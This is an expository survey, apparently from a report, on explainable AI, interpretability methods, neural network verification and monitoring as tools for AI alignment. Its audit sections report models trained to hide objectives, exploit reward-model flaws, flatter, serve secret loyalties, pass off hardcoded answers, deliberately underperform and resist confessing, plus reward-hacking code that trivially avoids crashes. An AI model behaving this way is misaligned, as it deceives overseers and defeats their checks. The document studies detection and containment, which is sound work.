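One XAI team, from Charles River Analytics and two universities, came close to studying goals. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus et al., 2021) describes how the team trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent usually finished most of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. The team wanted to produce explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy". That explanation implies that the agent would have gone straight if the enemy had not been there.

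To check, the researchers removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player to new places. The agent's score fell sharply every time. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations, and nothing in its behavior corresponded to avoiding an enemy. This was a failure of capability, unlike the CoinRun agent's, but experimenters exposed both by changing one part of the environment and watching whether the agent's behavior changed accordingly. Druce and colleagues also trained agents on CoinRun and measured how well they performed on new levels, but that score would not reveal a wrong goal if the coin stayed in its usual place.

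In the team's main user study, people defended a base in the strategy game StarCraft II and chose when to use an AI helper. The researchers had sabotaged the helpers so that they stopped attacking under certain conditions. One helper failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who had seen explanations performed better, and many had in effect learned a trojan's trigger, since they positioned their units to draw enemies out of the bad quadrant. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations.

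The participants also attributed goals to the helpers that the helpers did not have. Druce and colleagues report that behavior as simple as attacking the nearest enemy led people to describe elaborate beliefs and tactics. Some rejected correct explanations on the grounds that no human would fail that way. Better procedures can reduce such errors. In another XAI team's study, participants who followed a structured review modeled on the military's after-action review found more of an AI's reasoning flaws, with fewer false alarms.

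### Grad-CAM

Many explanations of image classifiers are saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most to the classifier's answer. Several XAI teams worked on saliency maps. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell et al., 2016) introduced one of the best-known methods the year before those teams started.

Grad-CAM uses a network's last convolutional layer, which still keeps track of where things are in the picture. The layer contains many feature maps. Each is a coarse grid that records where one learned pattern, such as a wheel, appears. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of map k at row i and column j, and let $y^c$ be the network's score for class c. A program first calculates how much a small increase in each value would raise the score, then averages over the Z squares of the grid:

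$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The result is a weight for each map. The program adds up the maps using these weights and sets any negative total to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Suppose the class is "truck" and the layer has two maps, one for wheels with a weight of 0.5 and one for sky with a weight of −0.2. In a square where the wheel map is 4 and the sky map is 0, the weighted total is 2, so the square lights up. In a square where the wheel map is 0 and the sky map is 5, the total is −1, which the program sets to 0, so the square stays dark. The program then enlarges the grid, which is 14 by 14 in some common networks, and lays it over the picture.

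Such a map can expose a shortcut. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%. The cue resembles TrojAI's natural trojans, but people could recognize this mistake because hair is easy to see in a picture and people agree that it should not be used to identify doctors.

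The researchers also made a sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM, by combining Grad-CAM with an older method, Guided Backpropagation. They showed 54 online workers maps from two networks that had given the same correct answer. The workers rated the more accurate network as more reliable, with an average score of 1.27 on a scale from −2 to 2. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the maps can help people place their trust in the better model.

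### When the maps ignore the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This eventually erased everything the networks had learned, so maps of what they had learned should have changed completely. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same.

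In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorize arbitrary answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the label. The maps that failed these tests looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training. A map that outlines a bird is convincing because people expect the evidence for "bird" to be in that part of the image.

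In the trust study, Guided Grad-CAM helped the workers choose the better network, yet its maps barely depended on the weights. The two networks also differed in architecture, which affects a saliency map even before training. The workers may therefore have been responding to the networks' design rather than to what the networks had learned.

The test's results can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, used pictures containing two objects and trained networks to label only one of them. Guided Backpropagation then passed, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label. A method that fails on one task may therefore still be useful on another. But nobody can tell whether it is useful by looking at the map, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) warns that common explanation tools can highlight variables with no statistical relationship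 to the outcome.

### From Network Dissection to causal tracing

Interpretability researchers try to find the cause of a network's behavior inside the network, then test it by changing it. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this approach with saliency maps, which show where in a picture the important evidence lies. The researchers wanted to know what a part of the network detects, and why.

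Their method, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, had introduced, examines one unit at a time. A unit here is one channel of a layer, equivalent to one of Grad-CAM's feature maps. A program marks the region A of each picture where the unit's activity is in its top 1%. A separate labeling program marks the region S that contains some concept, such as an airplane. The score is the overlap between the regions divided by their combined area, over many pictures:

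$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap S|}{|A\cup S|}$$

If the two regions each cover 100 squares and share 50, the score is 50/150, or 33%. Real scores are usually much lower. In a network trained to recognize kinds of scenes, one unit matched airplanes with a score of 9%, although no training picture was labeled "airplane". *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the method because most matches are weak, and because a match does not show that the network uses the unit for anything.

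The 2020 experiments answer the second criticism. When the researchers switched off four units that responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Switching off the 20 most important of the layer's 512 units lowered it to 53.5%, close to guessing. Accuracy across all 365 kinds of scene hardly changed, so the damage was specific to ski resorts.

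Network dissection is the best-documented link between DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program and current interpretability research. The first paper on the method appeared a month before XAI's teams started, so DARPA did not originate it, but the program funded its development. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) acknowledges this funding. David Bau, who co-developed the method, then helped apply similar experiments to language models.

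Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, investigated where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts. Their procedure, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, a program records all the internal activity as the model predicts "Seattle". In the second, it adds random noise to the words "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. In the third, it keeps the noise but restores one recorded piece of activity, h. The effect of h is the probability that this restoration recovers:

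$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{\text{noise},\,h\text{ restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noise}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The researchers then edited the weights of one middle layer so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. Their editing formula built on Bau's earlier method for image networks. The tracing method came instead from causal mediation analysis, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out in 2001 and Vig and colleagues applied to language models in 2020.

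### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Other methods that alignment researchers use developed separately. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. If h is the list of numbers at some layer, the probe calculates

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

where σ converts any number into a probability. To build a probe for false statements, researchers record h while the model processes statements they have labeled true or false. They then choose w and b so that p is high for the false ones. A good score means that the information is present in the layer, but the model may not use it. Researchers can check by pushing the activity along the direction w and watching whether the behavior changes. Anthropic's suppression of test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 was an intervention of this general kind.

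A probe needs labeled examples, which nobody has for a goal they have not thought of. Sparse autoencoders produce a list of candidate features without labels. Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues introduced them for language models in 2023, two years after XAI ended. The autoencoder is a small network that turns h into a long list of features f, then tries to rebuild h from them:

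$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

Training minimizes the error plus a penalty on the total amount of feature activity:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The penalty separates the features. Suppose a layer has two numbers but represents three concepts, as arrows of equal length in evenly spaced directions. The arrows sum to zero, so an activity h equal to twice the first arrow also equals three times the first plus one each of the second and third. Both descriptions rebuild h exactly, but the penalty is proportional to 2 for the first and 5 for the second, so training favors the one with a single active concept. A person or another model then examines the inputs that activate each feature and proposes a name for it.

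*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats Network Dissection's units, probe directions and autoencoder features as functions that turn an input into one number, so the same tests can apply to each. This shared form does not mean that one method developed from another.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of causal editing. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that trained autoencoders have found anything real, though the result does not prove that they haven't. Randomization tests by Adebayo and colleagues had shown much the same about visually appealing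 saliency maps eight years earlier.

### Audits for hidden objectives

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a wrong goal in a language model. They first trained a model on documents about flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws and hide this. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, so it had learned a general aim, not just how to exploit the specific flaws used in training.

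*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, and used sparse autoencoders, adversarial prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only prompt the model. This is the most direct evidence that interpretability can help find a goal-level failure. It is hard to say how much interpretability contributed, though, because the training data contained documents about the flaws the model exploited. A model that acquired a wrong goal by accident would come with no such documents.

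Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test with less favorable results. They made 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests, or passing off hardcoded answers as real solutions to programming problems. They implanted each behavior in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and combined each method with two kinds of training against confessing. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

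| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

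The three best tools worked without access to the model's internals. Honesty steering worsened results because it often led models to falsely admit to misbehavior, which caused the investigator to pursue false leads. Tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stricter training against confession.

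Sparse autoencoders had one clear success. In one of the models that were skeptical of AI regulation, the investigator discovered the skepticism in only 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone. With an autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because it could base its questions on features about regulation and criticism of government. But two of the prompting tools succeeded 15 times. In the models that hardcoded answers, the autoencoder found features related to programming contests, yet the investigator still asked only general questions about code. A better investigator might have made the connection, so some of these failures may become less common as AI agents improve.

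Two other results from 2025 suggest that access to a model's internals helps auditors. Minder and colleagues, whom Sheshadri and colleagues cite, compared a model's internal activity before and after extra training. With access to the differences, an AI agent identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. In an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Minder and colleagues' result also suggests that planted behavior may be unusually easy to find, because narrow training leaves a small, readable trace that a gradually learned goal may lack.

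### Trust without knowledge of goals

Critics of explainability can point out that an explanation may increase trust in a system without revealing its goal. In CoinRun, a coarse saliency map that highlighted the corner containing both the coin and the wall would have reassured anyone who expected the agent to pursue the coin. Training a system to give satisfying explanations could make the problem worse, since the system could win users' approval with reasons that merely sound right, much as OpenAI's robotic arm fooled the people evaluating it.

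XAI's defenders can fairly point out that the program measured more than satisfaction, and that people in its best studies learned when to stop relying on a system. Explanations have also helped to expose sabotage. Turek describes a Carnegie Mellon tool that helped people look for triggers in TrojAI's image classifiers. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors alone.

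The reply works only for failures that users can recognize. A user who thought the CoinRun agent had learned to seek the coin could have predicted its behavior in training, and so would have passed any test of their mental model that used the training levels.

The three questions about transfer have different answers for each method:

| Method | Could it find a wrong goal? | What must people know in advance? | Evidence on large models |
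|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Seldom; they can reveal a misleading cue | Which cues are inappropriate | Little; most tests used image classifiers |
| Changing an agent's surroundings | Yes, if the change separates the possible goals | What the possible goals are | Usable at any size, but a model may recognize the test |
| Linear probes | Yes, for aims that researchers can label | Labeled examples, though not the trigger | Cheap to run; strongest results come from planted behavior |
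| Sparse autoencoders | Yes, if the goal appears as a feature someone recognizes | No labels or trigger | Mixed at 70 billion parameters |
| Interventions on internal activity | They can confirm a suspected cause | What to change | Changed Sonnet 4.5's behavior in tests |

XAI itself therefore transfers to alignment more narrowly than interpretability as a whole does. XAI's saliency maps and user studies mostly addressed whether people could work with a system. Its more useful contributions to alignment were experiments that changed something and measured the effect, both in Amidar and in the networks that Bau and colleagues dissected. Even the newer methods remain weak where alignment researchers need them most. On AuditBench's hardest models, which learned their behavior from examples and had the stricter training against confessing to it, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than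 2.1 percentage points.

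## Neural network verification

Neural network verification seeks a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including any trojan trigger in that set. An audit, by contrast, can miss a problem because the auditors tried the wrong inputs or looked in the wrong part of the network. Researchers can now produce verification proofs for some networks with millions of parameters, but they don't know how to state the properties that matter most for alignment.

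### What a proof states

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set of inputs X, and a specification P, which is a precise statement of the property the network must satisfy. The claim to prove is

$$\text{for every } x \in X:\quad P(x, f(x))$$

For a road-sign classifier, X might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by no more than 8/255 at any pixel. P might require "stop" to outscore every other label. For a network that estimates how long an aircraft part will last, P might require the estimate to stay within a certain range whenever the sensor readings stay within their own specified ranges.

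A program called a verifier then searches for a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in X for which P is false. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive. Unlike randomized smoothing, most verifiers calculate with the network's weights, so their answers don't depend on a sample.

### Splitting into cases

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

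$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

As in Grad-CAM, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the specification requires that y never exceed 1.5.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, as does the second. The method therefore bounds their sum between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the specification. The bound is loose because it includes the case where both ReLUs output 1. This case is impossible because the first outputs 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the second only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

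Splitting the problem by which input is larger gives a tighter bound. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first ReLU outputs 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the specification holds.

Verifying a ReLU network can require checking very many cases. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Ten ReLUs give 1,024, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers rarely have to check that many, because many ReLUs stay in one state for the whole input set and need no split. Still, *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) says these either-or choices limit how far proof methods scale.

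Probably no verifier can be fast on every network. The SAT ReLU test problems are logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables, translated into networks so that finding a counterexample solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that no method can be.

### Reluplex and bound propagation

Guy Katz and colleagues made the first large advance with *Reluplex* (2017), a solver that delays splitting as long as it can. It describes the network with linear equations and a rule that each unit's output must equal the ReLU of its input, then searches for a counterexample. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver lets units break the ReLU rule temporarily, so a unit might have an input of −0.5 and an output of 0.3. The solver repairs such violations as it goes and splits a unit into two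 cases only when it has to. If no assignment of numbers satisfies all the equations and rules, there is no counterexample, and the property is proved.

The team tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The prototype uses 45 networks, each with 300 units. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each, and scores five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Proofs took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished, but these networks were ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. ACAS Xu suited verification because engineers could describe good advice in terms of a few physical quantities.

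Marabou, which succeeded Reluplex in 2019, handles more kinds of network and can divide a problem among many processors. Most leading tools now rely on a different idea, linear bound propagation, which keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Applied to both units of the small network, this gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1$$

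The inputs cancel, so the bound is exact without any splitting. The bound is looser for some other networks, such as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where the same method proves only that the output is at most 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. The verifier then splits one unit into its two cases and recalculates the bounds for each. It drops any case that the new bounds settle and splits the rest again. This procedure, called branch and bound, can still take exponential time, but good bounds settle large groups of cases at once.

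### The 2026 competition

Developers compare their tools at VNN-COMP, an annual competition. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, runs branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so AI is already making verifiers easier to write. A deliberately simple program solved 1,551, which suggests that nearly half the problems have become easy.

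| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 |

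A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The image generators have only five inputs, and some of the VGGNet16 problems change a single pixel. The vision transformers, whose design resembles a language model's, are far smaller. Their makers limited them to two or three layers and replaced a standard component with another. These networks were only about 60% accurate on CIFAR-10, and the problems concerned brightness changes of 1/255.

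Making a network easy to verify also lowers its accuracy. One problem set used state-of-the-art networks trained so that verifiers could prove them robust. The best one for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it robust on 35%. The top model on RobustBench classifies 94% correctly and withstands four known attacks on 74%, but this doesn't prove that other attacks would fail. A buyer has to choose between a proof of modest robustness and weaker evidence of much greater robustness.

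Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. Rounding, which caused the Patriot's failure at Dhahran, is a problem here too. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers when they run the network, so an output very close to the limit may satisfy the specification in one calculation and violate it in the other. The organizers hope to eventually require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

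### Assured Autonomy and runtime monitors

DARPA's Assured Autonomy program paid for some of this work. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) lists it as a funder, along with Air Force and Navy research offices, and reports that the networks and specifications became larger and more complex every year from 2020 to 2022. But the program was about whole machines, and a proof about a steering network doesn't show that a vehicle will stay on the road, since that also depends on its speed, its brakes and the road.

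Verifiers can cover more of a machine if engineers combine its neural network with equations for how the machine moves. One VNN-COMP problem set, cersyve, does this for simple control tasks whose state is two to six numbers, using networks with only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The specification requires that a system in a safe region still be in it one step later. If this is true everywhere in the region, the system can never leave. In another problem set, a network trained to imitate a small drone's motion replaces the equations. A proof then applies to the real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

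Assured Autonomy also funded runtime monitors, which can make a machine safer without a proof about its network. A monitor checks during operation whether the machine is close to the limit of what engineers have shown to be safe. If so, it hands control to a simpler controller that the engineers trust. For example, a driverless truck that travels at 20 meters per second and can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop, plus 10 meters if the handover takes half a second. If the monitor starts the handover before a stationary obstacle is within 50 meters, the truck will stop in time, whatever the network would have done.

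A safeguard that stops a truck when it gets too close to an obstacle helps with alignment more directly than a proof about pixels, because it works whether the network has misread a sign or learned the wrong goal. But it needs a correct distance measurement and a safe fallback, which a truck usually has because it can stop. An AI agent repairing a company's servers has no single measurement equivalent to distance from an obstacle, and stopping halfway might do more damage than continuing.

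### No specification for an honest model

The main obstacle to applying neural network verification to alignment is that nobody has written a specification for "does not deceive" or "pursues the intended goal" over the inputs of a language model. Faster verifiers would not help, because a verifier can only check a network against a specification.

Part of the difficulty is defining the set of inputs, since sentences have no obvious equivalent of a small brightness change. In one attempt, the safeNLP problems, researchers took questions such as "Am I talking to a robot?", generated rewordings, and had a language model turn each into a list of numbers. They drew a box around those numbers and asked whether a small classifier gave the same answer throughout the box. The box may miss rewordings nobody generated and include points that match no sentence. Any proof also covers only the classifier,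 not the language model that produced the numbers.

Deception is even harder to define, because it depends on what the model believes. "The backup finished" is honest if the model has evidence that the backup finished and deceptive if it has evidence that the backup failed. A specification that covers only inputs and outputs can't always distinguish the two cases. Researchers could add a linear probe for false statements, and the specification could then forbid the model from asserting anything the probe rates as probably false. A verifier might one day prove that a model meets this specification, but the model could still deceive if the probe misread its beliefs.

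The CoinRun agent shows when verification could detect a wrong goal. "The agent reaches the coin" is a usable specification because the game records whether the agent reaches it. An agent that had learned to go right would pass if X contained only the training levels, where the coin is always at the right. If X contained every reachable position for the coin, a powerful enough verifier would return a level in which the agent runs past it. People would have to know the intended goal and include in X the situations that distinguish it from other goals. They can do neither for a general-purpose assistant, so the missing-loss objection applies here too.

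### Checking actions against a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) agree that a rule such as "never lies" is hard to formalize. They propose verifying the effects of an AI system's actions, using a world model that predicts those effects, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves an action meets the specification according to the world model.

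Suppose an AI system proposes a schedule for the valves in a chemical plant. The world model describes how the pressure in each tank responds to the valves and to a range of possible disturbances. The specification sets a maximum pressure. The plant carries out the schedule only if the verifier proves that no disturbance in the range could push a tank over the limit. Nobody has to understand the AI system or know its goals, since a schedule from a misaligned system must pass the same check. For tasks like this, the proposal avoids having to specify an honest model.

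The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

An error rate of one in 1,000 per step guarantees only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. Raising that chance to 99% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. Engineers can model some machines that accurately, but probably not the behavior of a city or a market.

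Critics doubt that adequate world models are possible for the dangers that matter most. A proof applies to symbols, and someone must still show that the symbols match the world. Even a modeler who knew the laws of physics perfectly would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Such models are far off in biology. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* points out that scientists don't know what much of human RNA does, and compares the knowledge required to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Proving that a DNA synthesizer will never make anything harmful would take that knowledge. It isn't needed to prove that the synthesizer will refuse the sequences on a fixed list, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with narrow guarantees of this kind.

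They reply to the broader objection that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that it can allow for a wide range of human behavior instead of predicting what people will do. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model.

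The last reply is the weakest. A system can succeed without an accurate forecast at the start by correcting its mistakes as it goes. Its knowledge may also be spread through its weights in a form no auditor can check. And if the verifier allows for a wide range of human behavior, it will reject useful actions that would be dangerous only if someone reacted very strangely.

Another objection is that it is hard to confirm that a proof applies to a particular physical machine. A chatbot company's customer can't tell whether the system answering over the internet is the one the proof describes. Even someone with physical access to the machine would have to rule out altered chips and manufacturing defects. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building up from simple hardware that reveals tampering, but developers would have to replace much of today's equipment.

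Critics also expected AI to become good enough to help only when it was too late. This objection mostly no longer applies to writing proofs, because AI systems now prove major mathematical results in forms that computers can check. But success in mathematics is little evidence that AI can build an accurate model of a human body or a society.

### Proofs about the surrounding software

Proofs about ordinary software are much further along than proofs about neural networks. They concern the programs around a model, such as the operating system that controls which files the model can open. People write such programs with a definite purpose, and verifiers can analyze them piece by piece.

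The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access). Its developers proved that the code meets its specification. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

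In 2012, DARPA began High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program that applied seL4 and similar methods to military vehicles. Its test vehicles included a small quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. On the helicopter, a red team started with control of a less critical part of the computer but could not break out of it to interfere with the flight. The proofs made a break-in much less damaging without requiring anyone to predict how it would happen.

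Few others copied this, mainly because of the cost, which has since fallen sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*). Nobody has to read them because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, a small program checks each proof and rejects any invalid one, so it doesn't matter if a language model sometimes writes nonsense.

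The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by feeding it random data and looking for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each proof replaces these random tests with a guarantee that the program will exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee assumes a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

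This project could cover 123 libraries because "does not crash" means the same thing for all of them. That requirement is also weak, because a program that exits immediately without doing anything never crashes. Anthropic's reward-hacking models used nearly the same trick to pass their tests. If developers rewarded a model only for proofs that its code doesn't crash, they might get useless code with valid proofs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by two employees of a verification company, argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove. With a complete specification, a proof checker would be far harder to game than a set of tests.

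Verified software can also help contain a misaligned model. A formally verified kernel could stop an AI agent from opening files or network connections it has no permission to use, whatever its goal. But the kernel enforces the permissions people set, so it would not have stopped the Claude models that a misconfigured test had connected to the internet.

One proposal would combine the two kinds of proof. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that extracts the algorithm learned by a network trained to add numbers and converts it to Python code. The researchers then proved that this code adds any numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. If the method worked for a large model, people could replace parts of the model with code they can read and verify. The speaker calls the example a toy, and addition already has a known, exact specification.

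### CLARA

DARPA's newest program in this area, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), tries to design systems that are easier to check from the start. It combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, DARPA argues that machine learning provides weak assurance because it is hard to explain. Automated reasoning is easier to verify but has been hard to apply to large, messy problems.

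Proposals were due in April 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports awards of up to $2 million per project, for a 15-month first phase and an optional nine-month second phase. Some teams will develop the combined systems, and others will develop a software library that connects them. Suggested uses include planning military operations, managing supply chains and treating patients with several conditions.

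A supply planner could combine these parts. A neural network estimates from satellite pictures how much weight each bridge can carry. A rule forbids sending a truck over a bridge that can't support it, and a reasoning program finds a route and lists the steps that justify it. A person can check every step and read the planner's written objective. A goal like the CoinRun agent's "go right" couldn't develop in the rules, but it could still develop in the network. And if the network overestimates how much a bridge can carry, the reasoning program will give a valid argument for a dangerous route.

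Alignment researchers would gain most from this design if it could match general-purpose models. So far it suits problems that people can break down into rules, but language models are useful largely because they handle requests that nobody has reduced to rules.

### Goals, triggers and scale

Verification does better on hidden triggers than on the other two questions about transfer. Suppose a specification requires a network to classify a stop sign correctly whatever appears in a 12-pixel patch in one corner of the image. A complete verifier with enough time would either find a patch that activates a trojan, such as a yellow square, or prove that none exists. The tester has to choose the patch's size and position but doesn't need to know what it looks like or whether anyone planted a trojan.

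Nothing comparable exists for wrong goals outside settings like CoinRun, where people can state the goal and list the situations. Monitors and checks on actions require only a definition of unacceptable outcomes. They limit the harm a wrong goal can do, but they don't reveal that the goal is wrong.

Frontier models are currently too large for direct proofs. The 70-billion-parameter model that Sheshadri and colleagues audited is about 900,000 times larger than the biggest network in VNN-COMP's vision transformer set. Proofs about kernels and software libraries don't become harder as the model grows, because they don't describe the model. HACMS and seL4 are therefore more clearly useful for containing frontier models than Assured Autonomy's network proofs are for checking them.

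## What defense research calls ask for

An agency's call for proposals limits a research program much as a specification limits a verifier, which can check only the property someone has specified. The call sets a measure of success and a threat model, meaning the agency's assumptions about what causes failure and what that cause can do. If the threat model includes only attackers, a team gets no credit for finding a wrong goal that nobody planted, and it may even lose points.

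DARPA issued four of the five calls compared here, and the fifth was for the TrojAI program. In SABER, which followed GARD, red teams attack military vehicles and drones. The In the Moment program compares an algorithm's decisions with those of human experts.

| Call | Assumed source of failure | Object tested | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI (2019) | Someone tampers with a model's training | A finished neural network, without its training data | Accuracy of a detector's probabilities on hidden models |
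| GARD (2019) | Someone manipulates a model's inputs or training data | Image, audio and video models | Share of lost accuracy that a defense recovers |
| In the Moment (2022) | Experts disagree about the right decision, so people have no standard for trusting an algorithm | Algorithms that make medical triage decisions | Closeness to trusted experts, and how well this predicts trust |
| SABER (2025) | An enemy attacks the AI in a vehicle or drone | Complete vehicles and drones in the field | Damage done by a red team, weighed against its time and costs |
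| AI Forge (2026) | Varies by challenge, and includes the system's own goals | Mostly frontier models and AI agents | No shared numerical target; each project ends with a demonstration |

### Accidental flaws in TrojAI and GARD

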